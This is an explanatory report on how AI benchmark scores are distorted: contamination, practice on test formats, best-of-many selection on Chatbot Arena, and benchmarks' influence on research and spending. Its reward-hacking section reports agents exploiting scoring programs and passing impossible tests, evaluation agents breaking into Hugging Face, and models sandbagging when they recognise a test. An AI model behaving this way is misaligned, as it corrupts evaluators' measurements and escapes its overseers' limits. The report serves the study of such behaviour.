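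One of Costa's checks used seven systems that METR had measured with both the original and the expanded set of tasks. He estimated that a doubling of the horizon on the old scale corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so an eightfold increase would become about twelvefold. If the new tasks had changed every horizon by the same percentage, a doubling would have remained a doubling. Anyone who joined old scores to new ones without a correction would therefore see a change in the growth rate that came partly from the change of tasks.

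Seven systems are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely. The 95% interval for the factor runs from about 2.03 to 2.6, so the true distortion could be very small. Costa's calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, although their margins of error are wide.

Costa also compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The result depended on the scale he used. In raw percentages, a gain of 10 points on MMLU corresponded to about 13 on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, gains on the two tests were about equal. Log-odds suit scores that cannot exceed 100%, but they may not be the right scale here, particularly since MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of answer options.

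The record also depends heavily on one organisation. Of the 71 quantitative results other than release dates that Costa collected, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in METR's approach could affect all of them, and they can't confirm one another as results from separate laboratories could. Costa chose his systems for a particular analysis, so the percentage doesn't apply to AI research as a whole. But a forecaster who relies on the time horizon has few independent measurements to check it against.

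It is also hard to tell what has driven the progress, because only seven of the 62 systems had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used in training. Developers of closed models had mostly not disclosed enough for an estimate, and none of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a METR horizon.

To deal with the breaks between versions, Costa recommends that evaluators run the same systems on the old and new versions before retiring a test. The systems should come from different developers and span the range of scores on the old version. He estimates that detecting a 10% distortion in METR's scale would take about 31 systems, more than four times as many as he had.

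## Gaming: how scores rise without ability and how tests guard against it

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) quotes the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) treats the law as a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement.

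A benchmark score tracks an ability only while improving the ability is the easiest way to raise the score. In the equation score = loading × ability + error, gaming raises the error and leaves the ability where it was. This can happen in four ways:

- Contamination: test items or their answers get into the training data.
- Training on the test task: developers prepare a model for the kind of question in the test, without using the questions themselves.
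- Selective reporting: a company tries many versions or runs and publishes the best.
- Exploiting the scorer: a system gets credit for a task it hasn't done.

A score can mislead without any dishonesty, though the word "gaming" suggests it. A company can contaminate its training data without knowing it, or sensibly prepare a model for a useful kind of task.

### Contamination

People copy published test items into forums, code repositories and study guides. Companies then collect those pages as training text, and their models learn to predict the answers. OpenAI's models apparently learned fixes from SWE-bench Verified this way.

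A developer can check for overlap between training tasks and benchmark items before training. In a thorough example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. The researchers looked for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning. They compared full instructions with full problem statements because a shortened version could hide a match. The check covered only their own training tasks, so it could not rule out that the underlying model had already been trained on the test items.

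Matching text is the easiest of these checks to run and to defeat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrased test items get past it, and that training sets derived from a benchmark can too. *soft contamination* examines training examples that share a test item's content but none of its word sequences. It raises the concern that a model trained on such examples may improve on the whole benchmark, including items that have no duplicate in the training data. Deleting the duplicated items from the test would not remove that benefit.

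Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they have to infer contamination from scores. The most direct method is to write new items as similar as possible to the old ones and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Evaluators can also change the names and numbers in old items, which takes less work, but a model can still recognise the structure of the problem.

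Either method can falsely suggest contamination when the fresh items are harder than the old ones. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the old items and 80% on the fresh ones, while a model that predates the benchmark scores 60% and 55%. The fresh items are probably harder, and only about half of the new model's drop needs another explanation.

Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and found that every kind of system did much worse on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than on ARC-AGI-1. Even Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 93.0% to 68.8%. They could not tell whether large models' high scores within each version came from better reasoning or from contamination and tuning. But people also did worse on the second version. In studies the survey cites, the average person scored 77% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough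 because different people took each version, but it suggests that much of the models' drop came from harder puzzles.

By November the drop had almost disappeared. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. This doesn't settle the question of contamination, because ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles had been online for 20 months by then.

### Training on the test task

A student who practises multiple-choice papers will probably do better on a multiple-choice exam, even if none of the questions come up again. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines the same effect in language models and stresses that training on similar tasks is "not a malpractice". Developers who know how the field will test a model can reasonably include similar material in its training. This becomes a problem when someone compares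 a model that has had this practice with one that hasn't.

Their remedy is to give every model the same practice:

1. Choose a set of training examples for the task, such as multiple-choice questions that are not in the test.
2. Fine-tune every model on that same set, which means giving it a short period of further training.
3. Test the models and compare the new scores.

A model that had already practised should gain little from step 2, while one that hadn't should catch up. Any remaining gap is better evidence of a difference in underlying ability.

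Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this adjustment to openly available models released before and after November 2023. Before the adjustment, newer models trained with the same amount of computing power scored about 7 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice test MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K, so developers seemed to have learned to use computing power more efficiently. The adjustment removed this advantage. On MMLU, old and new models then followed the same relationship between computing power and accuracy.

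Giving all models the same practice also undermines some claims about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability above a certain model size. Without this adjustment, small models score near chance on MMLU, and accuracy climbs steeply as size increases. With it, accuracy starts to rise at a much smaller size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that emergent behaviour largely vanishes, even in cases where the choice of scoring rule could not explain it. Many of the small models evidently had more ability than their scores showed, because the test format was unfamiliar.

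How damaging this is depends on what the score is used for. Someone who wants a model to solve school arithmetic has no reason to object that it practised school arithmetic. Readers are misled, though, if they take the 17 points as evidence of better reasoning in general. The remedy also has limits. It requires permission to train the model, which companies seldom give outsiders for their best systems, and it makes no sense for a test like ARC, which is meant to show how a system copes without preparation.

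For closed models, evaluators can instead compare the gain on a well-known benchmark with the gain on a private test of the same skill. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when no rival had reached 8%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it was the first Claude model that Anthropic had developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5. This pattern would be expected if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. But the two tests may measure different things, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

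### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, has been among the most influential leaderboards for language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the votes into ratings, which work much like Elo ratings. The model assumes, among other things, that each rating comes from an unbiased sample of comparisons.

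Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They saw no private versions from academic laboratories.

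Choosing the best of many versions inflates the rating even if the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually one that was lucky with its voters. Suppose N versions have the same true rating and luck moves each measured rating up or down with standard deviation σ. The chance that all N measured ratings fall below a given value is the chance for one version raised to the power N. For ten versions, that chance is one half at 1.5σ above the true rating, so the highest measured rating is more than 1.5σ too high half the time. Its average excess is almost the same.

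Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B in the Arena without disclosing that they were the same model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard error (σ) of each rating is about 11 points.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best | In points, if σ is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
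| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons, an edge few users would notice. On a crowded leaderboard, that lead can still move a model up several places. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

The gain can be larger when the versions differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a bigger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. For a simulation, they report a gain from private testing of about 100 points with 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points with 20 versions in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the first implies a σ of about 65 and the second a σ of about 27. Both are well above what luck with voters would produce, so most of the simulated gain must come from differences in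 quality between the versions.

LMArena made a similar objection in its public reply, comparing the simulation to complaining that the best shooter in a basketball league looks good only because someone picked him out of all the players. It also said that any company could submit more models and that those choosing to submit fewer were not being treated unfairly. It added that the Arena publishes a rating only for the model a company releases, not the highest rating from its tests.

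LMArena is right that picking the better of two different models is a real improvement, at least in what voters like. Suppose that the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 11 points, as before. The best measured rating will be about 35 points above the average, of which about 27 are real and 8 are luck. New votes after the release would remove the 8 points if the Arena discarded the votes from the private tests. If it kept 3,000 old votes and added 9,000 new ones, a quarter of the luck would remain.

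The reply is weaker on fairness. A company that tests 27 versions has more scores to choose from than a company that tests one, and Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only after asking why their own model appeared so rarely. The published rating also did not always belong to the released model. Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower.

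Private testing also gives a company more of the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Increasing the Arena's share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatically judged test built from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. This is another case of training on the test task, and the narrowness of the gain is strong evidence that the model learned what suits the Arena. The experiment does not show how much any company gained on the Arena itself.

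The paper was written mostly by people who work or worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and it discloses this. It recommends that the Arena publish the result of every version tested and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. It also recommends that the Arena retire open and closed models at equal rates, list every retirement, and show visitors the models whose ratings are least certain, regardless of who made them. Publishing every result would help most, since a reader who knows that a company tested 27 versions can discount its best score accordingly.

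The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one system. ARC Prize's 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra was the best of several runs, but it isn't misleading because the foundation published the others. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, also disclosed how they selected scores. They ran each public game once, reran those with scores below 80 using a stronger model or more effort, and kept the higher score. Because a rerun could only raise the result, their 98.98% is a generous estimate of what the system would score in a single attempt at each game.

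### Credit without the task

The other routes depend mainly on what developers do, but an AI agent can also raise its own score. Training rewards the agent for whatever the scoring program accepts, so it may find an output that earns full marks without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Audits have found rates of gaming from under 1% to over 75%. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. On the research tasks the model could see how the scoring program worked, which probably explains much of the difference. Because the rate depends on the test as well as the model, a rate measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another.

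These counts depend on reviewers noticing the exploit, so they are probably too low. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), avoids this problem by changing the tests on coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions has to fail, so every pass is a sign of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. *BAITBENCH* plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks so that the evaluator knows where to look. Both measure how an agent behaves when it has an opportunity to cheat, not how often ordinary benchmarks offer one.

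A scoring program can also give undeserved credit when nobody is trying to exploit it. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. In some of these tasks the right response is to leave the booking alone, and the program checked little beyond whether the booking was unchanged. Running a do-nothing agent before publishing a benchmark takes very little work and would have revealed this flaw.

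Other repairs have greater drawbacks. Evaluators can keep the scoring program where the agent can't read or change it, and score the finished work again on data the agent has never seen. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, because agents also use tests legitimately to find their mistakes. Evaluators must also decide how to count the runs in which they catch an exploit. If a system passes 40% of its tasks and 30% of those passes are exploits, its real success rate is 28%. Dropping those runs from the total instead of counting them as failures would give about 32%.

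Agents can exploit systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Scores can also understate ability, since some models recognise when they are being tested or do worse work than they could and don't disclose it.

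### Hidden and renewed items

The standard defence against contamination is a held-out set of questions that developers never see. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company's computers, where the model runs. ARC Prize therefore calls the sets it uses for these tests semi-private. It requires the companies to agree to zero data retention, meaning they keep no copy of the questions or answers, and it turns off web search so that a model can't leak a puzzle in a query. It acknowledges that some leakage may still occur over time.

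ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can practise on the public puzzles, so overfitting should raise scores there first. If the gap between the two scores narrows over the years, the hidden puzzles may be leaking. But the gap also narrows when models approach 100% on both sets, so it is now little help in detecting leaks among the top models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

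Comparing public and semi-private scores also requires knowing which set is harder. For open submissions, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the results on the two sets are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. It describes ARC-AGI-3's public games as the harder set and expects semi-private scores to be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Exposure to the public games could explain this, but so could chance, since there are only 25 of them. The difference is also well within the 15 points allowed.

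ARC Prize also protects its hidden test sets by testing only models that it selects. A commercial provider must normally earn more than $10 million a month to qualify. The theory is that a company with many customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles. This safeguard is plausible, but protecting the hidden sets this way keeps most small developers off the verified leaderboard. If ARC Prize believes that someone has targeted its hidden sets, it can ban them and remove their results.

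Hiding test items also keeps outsiders from criticizing them. Researchers found the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam because anyone could read the questions. Only a small group can see ARC Prize's private sets, so nobody else can check them for similar faults. An independent panel of three academics can review ARC Prize's methods, but it doesn't review every result.

Replacing test items limits the damage from a leak, and ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. This is expensive. Session fees for ARC-AGI-3's human testers alone exceeded $55,000, and designing the games must have cost far more.

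### Limiting what each score reveals

Even if a test set stays secret, entrants learn a little about its answers each time they submit a system and see the score. After hundreds of submissions, they may have kept many changes that happen to help on those items and no others.

Competitions have traditionally responded by limiting daily submissions or rounding scores. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a more principled rule in 2015, the Ladder algorithm. The leaderboard stores each entrant's best published score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

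Suppose the step is one percentage point and an entrant's four submissions would score 70.3%, 70.9%, 70.1% and 71.8%. The leaderboard shows 70, 70, 70 and 72. The entrant can't tell whether the second version was slightly better or slightly worse than the first, and so can't build on small, lucky differences.

The protection requires more test items. For a single system tested once, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. With the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on the leaderboard's error shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness, so that halving the limit takes about 5.7 times as many. It also showed that any further improvement would solve a more general statistical problem that researchers had been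 stuck on for years.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a broader method for analysts who want more than a ranking from the hidden data. Analysts can query the data only through a differentially private algorithm, which adds enough random noise that no single item has much effect on the answer. The Ladder is more accurate for leaderboards.

Repeated submissions may do less harm in practice than the theory allows. When researchers rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a popular reading-comprehension benchmark, they found no evidence that years of reuse had caused overfitting. The Ladder also does little against a lucky gain larger than its step. With a σ of 11 points on the Arena, a step of 10 points would not stop a company from benefiting from the best of 27 versions. A step of 30 usually would, but it would also hide most real improvements.

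### When secrecy blocks the test

ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider whose models it tests, and in June 2026 this rule kept it from testing one of the strongest models available. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect the same day, the company keeps all prompts and outputs of covered models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified tests, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

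Both sides had good reasons. Anthropic wanted to detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests, such as an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations, and it says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. ARC's puzzles would probably not have leaked, but ARC Prize had no way to check, and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set has only 120 puzzles. Making an exception for one company would also have made it harder to refuse others.

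The policy changed largely because of pressure from paying customers. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, hospitals and law firms had found it difficult to use the models with confidential information. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account while automated monitoring continues. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

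ARC Prize's results now include Fable 5, which scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and has no score for ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated 9 June, when the model was released, rather than when ARC Prize tested it. Someone who relied on that date would wrongly conclude that an independent score was available at release.

### Reading transcripts and working inside companies

Even when the test set is hidden, someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did, to tell whether it earned its score honestly. ARC Prize publishes replays of its ARC-AGI-3 runs, so anyone can check them. The main drawback is the time this takes. If an agent exploits the scoring in 1% of its runs, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance. Evaluators can have a language model read every transcript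 and flag the suspicious ones for review, but it may miss unfamiliar exploits.

Transcripts from the final test also can't show what happened before it. Only the company knows what was in the training data, how many versions it tried and which results it left out. In late 2026 two companies began to let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each assess its work from inside, within an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

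Evaluators with this access could settle questions that comparing scores leaves open, such as whether Opus 5 had practised on games like ARC's. Such access is scarce, since few organisations have the necessary expertise and METR is already working with both companies. The public sees only part of what the evaluators see, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

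## How benchmarks steer what researchers build

Competition for high scores also affects what people build. David Patterson wrote in a short 2012 essay on computer architecture, the design of processors, that benchmarks shape a field "for better or worse." Architects at first published results that nobody could compare. They then went through five measures of speed, each of which Patterson considered better than the last.

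| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average instruction time | how long a typical instruction takes | how many instructions a job needs |
| MIPS | millions of instructions per second | how many instructions a job needs |
| MEGAFLOPS | millions of operations per second on numbers with a fractional part | everything else a program does |
| Dhrystone | speed on a small artificial program that imitates ordinary software | speed on the software people use |
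| SPEC CPU | average speed-up over a reference computer on a set of real programs | programs unlike those in the set |

The trouble with MIPS follows from a formula that architects use:

time per program = instructions per program × clock cycles per instruction × time per clock cycle

MIPS leaves out the number of instructions a program needs. This mattered in the 1980s, when Patterson and others argued for processors with simple instructions over those with complex ones. Engineers at the computer maker DEC found that a complex design needed only about 75% as many instructions as a simple one for the same program, but five to six times as many clock cycles per instruction. At the same clock speed, the simple design would have five to six times the MIPS but would finish the program only about four times as fast.

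SPEC avoids this by timing whole programs. If the reference computer takes 600 seconds on one program and a new computer takes 150, the new one gets a ratio of 4. If its ratio on a second program is 2, the geometric mean of the two ratios is about 2.8.

Patterson thought that good benchmarks settle debates and speed up progress. Computer performance had been improving by 25% a year, and from the mid-1980s the rate was 50%. Over a decade, the first rate makes computers about 9 times faster and the second about 58 times. He attributed the change partly to fair comparison between designs and partly to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Architects also learned in those years to make a processor work on several instructions at once. They could not have got that technique from a benchmark, but they could use a good one to test whether a particular version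 of it improved performance. A blog post from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, says in a similar discussion that correlation and causation are hard to separate, but that good shared metrics probably did help.

Patterson's example of a bad benchmark was Dhrystone, an artificial program whose output nobody needs. A manufacturer can tune a chip, or the compiler that translates programs for it, to that one short piece of code. Textbooks had discredited Dhrystone by 1990, yet in 2012 makers of embedded chips, the kind inside household appliances and cars, still quoted it. He complained that customers couldn't tell a real breakthrough from a chip that ran Dhrystone fast but real programs slowly.

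Even SPEC had become dated, because its organisers kept choosing old programs written in older languages such as C and C++. Patterson cited a survey which found that only 25% of programs were still being written in such languages. His essay introduced a study that tried to measure what SPEC left out. The study measured the speed, power and energy of 61 programs on eight Intel processors from a seven-year period. It divided the programs into four groups, based on whether they were written in an older language or Java and whether they could spread their work over several processors.

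Results from the traditional group, single-processor programs in older languages, did not predict those of any other group. Results from parallel programs in older languages did not predict those from parallel programs in Java either. The measurements also contradicted the beliefs that putting several processors on a chip saves more energy than letting one processor alternate between tasks, and that recent chips that execute instructions in order are more efficient than modern ones that rearrange them. An architect who relied on the traditional programs could easily have chosen the wrong design for most new software.

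*Ethical Considerations of Benchmarking* (Kariofillis, Liu and Enright Jerger, 2024) argues that the choice of benchmarks builds values into the finished chip. For example, a designer judged only on speed has little reason to save energy.

Patterson repeated the remark years later in a talk described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Optimizing What Exactly?* He wanted every field to have a suite of real programs and an organisation that keeps it up to date. For machine-learning chips that organisation was MLPerf, and he thought its programs might need replacing more often than SPEC's. He had also helped found Embench for embedded chips, because people were still designing them with "the wrong benchmarking technology".

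### From a score to a training task

A benchmark usually begins to influence AI research by giving methods scores on the same test, which lets researchers rank them without agreeing on why any of them works. Government agencies have deliberately used benchmarks this way. The US defence research agency DARPA funded speech-recognition research that led to a benchmark called TIMIT. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a history and textbook of machine learning, ranking algorithms on a shared dataset then became central to applied work for decades. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) reports that the US standards institute NIST spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face-recognition challenge, to draw researchers towards a technology that the Department of Defense wanted.

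A benchmark can favour a method as well as a topic. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching deep trees of possible moves, because that improved play.

Researchers have an incentive to get good benchmark scores because the scores help them publish. According to Trosten, a machine-learning researcher, the standard deep-learning paper presents a new method, tests it on a few well-known datasets and reports that it beats all earlier methods, which makes the paper worth publishing. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, conclude that when the best journals and conferences demand a record score, the safest choice is a small improvement to a proven method. *Position* (2026) argues that machine-learning papers should be judged by their ideas, and says that reviewers still often judge them by benchmark numbers. Companies have a similar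 incentive when they launch a model, because customers and journalists compare the scores.

Money, computing power and staff come next. This step is the hardest to document in AI because companies seldom explain why they fund one project over another. *Benefits and Liabilities*, a slide from TPC, the organisation that runs the standard database benchmarks, suggests why benchmarks might influence those choices. It lists "Something managers can understand (!)" among the advantages of a good benchmark. A manager who can't judge a new training method can still see that a score rose from 40 to 60 and that a rival's is 70.

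Companies' purchases are better documented, and many of them closely resemble benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. The model works inside an environment, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a shopping website. A benchmark for agents also consists of a task, an environment and a grader. A developer who wants a better score on a coding benchmark can therefore commission thousands of new tasks in the same format without using any item from the test.

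For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make, sell or use these environments. Most put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. At $1,000 each, $1 million would buy 1,000 tasks, twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. One founder said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, while a good replica of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

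Training tasks have to be the right difficulty for the model. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the scores don't show which strategies to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one person suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As models improve, training tasks therefore become too easy, just as benchmarks do, and the companies have to keep buying harder ones.

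The interviews also provide direct evidence that people model training tasks on benchmarks. People in the industry describe coding tasks as "SWE-bench-style". The start-up Prime Intellect has offered bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher thought the best people to write training tasks were probably those who create benchmarks "that actually get used". An employee of an environment company estimated that requests for training material outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

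### How large the market is

Estimates of spending differ widely, partly because they cover different things. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic's spending on those environments below $500 million. Wing also has a financial interest in this market, as one of the investors that put $40 million into Bespoke Labs, which makes environments used both to train and to test agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

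More recent figures are larger but less specific. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce training data and assess models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Most of Mercor's business is work by human experts, so its revenue doesn't measure the market for environments. But the company is moving into that market, and in July it bought a start-up that specialises in environments, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

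According to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the leading labs' data budgets for 2026 at more than $10 billion and said that some high-quality software tasks now sold for five figures. Chinese labs also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, with no separate figure for environments.

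All this is still much less than the labs spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, roughly double the previous year's. But the choice of tasks affects how labs use that computing. One company in the business estimates that training a model on a single task takes about $2,400 of computing, more than most tasks cost to buy. Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that labs were intensely focused on expanding the computing they devote to reinforcement learning.

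None of these figures measures how much of the money is spent on tasks that resemble a particular benchmark. Companies also train models to use spreadsheets because customers want this, and they would presumably do so without a benchmark. Three well-known cases show more clearly what a benchmark can change.

### ImageNet and deep learning

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 it was the basis of an annual competition in which programs had to choose which of 1,000 categories each picture belonged to. Patterson's essay credited benchmarks with dramatic advances in computer vision. Later in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the competition by a large margin. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

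AlexNet's creators presented it at a leading conference in December 2012, and in 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of work on AI evaluation, notes that competing approaches such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks lost ground quickly around 2014.

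How much of this ImageNet caused is a matter of judgement, and the strongest claims come from researchers who used it, not its creators. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun later identified AlexNet's result as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). Hinton was one of AlexNet's creators, and all three had championed neural networks for decades, so they had an obvious interest in this account. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma and that it took a striking result on a test everyone understood to change people's minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks, acceptance might have taken many more years or never come.

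Critics of benchmarks largely agree that benchmarks steered AI research towards deep learning, but disagree about whether this was good. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped deep learning to rise and left AI with a "monoculture". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* summarises their argument as being that tests that measure little except accuracy favour deep learning, because its accuracy improves reliably with more data and computing power. Rival methods got less credit for their other strengths. For example, a method that explains its decisions would not score higher on ImageNet for doing so.

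This agreement between admirers and critics makes it likely that ImageNet sped up the shift, but it is much weaker evidence that the shift depended on ImageNet. Deep networks had already improved speech recognition by 2012, and fast graphics processors were making large networks practical in any case. Besides measuring performance, ImageNet supplied over a million labelled pictures for training, which large networks needed and smaller datasets could not provide. A secret test set with no training pictures might have had far less influence.

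### SWE-bench and coding agents

SWE-bench, the set of real bug reports from Python projects, has influenced coding agents by giving companies a format for training tasks, whereas ImageNet helped persuade researchers to adopt a method. These tasks copy the benchmark's parts, including its two sets of hidden tests. Barber and Denain's interviewees use the benchmark's own labels for these tests when they describe what they sell.

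Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, attribute rising scores on SWE-bench to reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since coding and mathematics were the first subjects companies built this kind of training for. But SemiAnalysis, which published the report, lacks access to the labs' training records, and companies that sell training environments have a commercial incentive to say that environments matter. OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified also cast doubt on what the rising scores mean.

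It is less clear that anyone began working on coding because of SWE-bench. Coding now brings in more than 70% of the leading labs' API revenue, according to the SemiAnalysis discussion that 许 reports. Companies also want agents that can write their own research code. They had good reasons to train models to code even without a benchmark, so SWE-bench probably influenced the form of the tasks more than the choice of subject.

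A grader that only runs tests gives the same reward to an elegant fix and a clumsy one. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the tests but some have better engineering trade-offs. A model can also learn to look up the real fix in later versions of the project. Interviewees said preventing such tricks was their most important quality standard.

Sellers have since begun to move away from the original pattern. One founder described newer environments in which the agent has a code editor, a project management site and a task tracker, as a human programmer does. This change seems to come from what customers need, which suggests that SWE-bench did not permanently fix the direction of training.

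### ARC-AGI, reasoning systems and refinement loops

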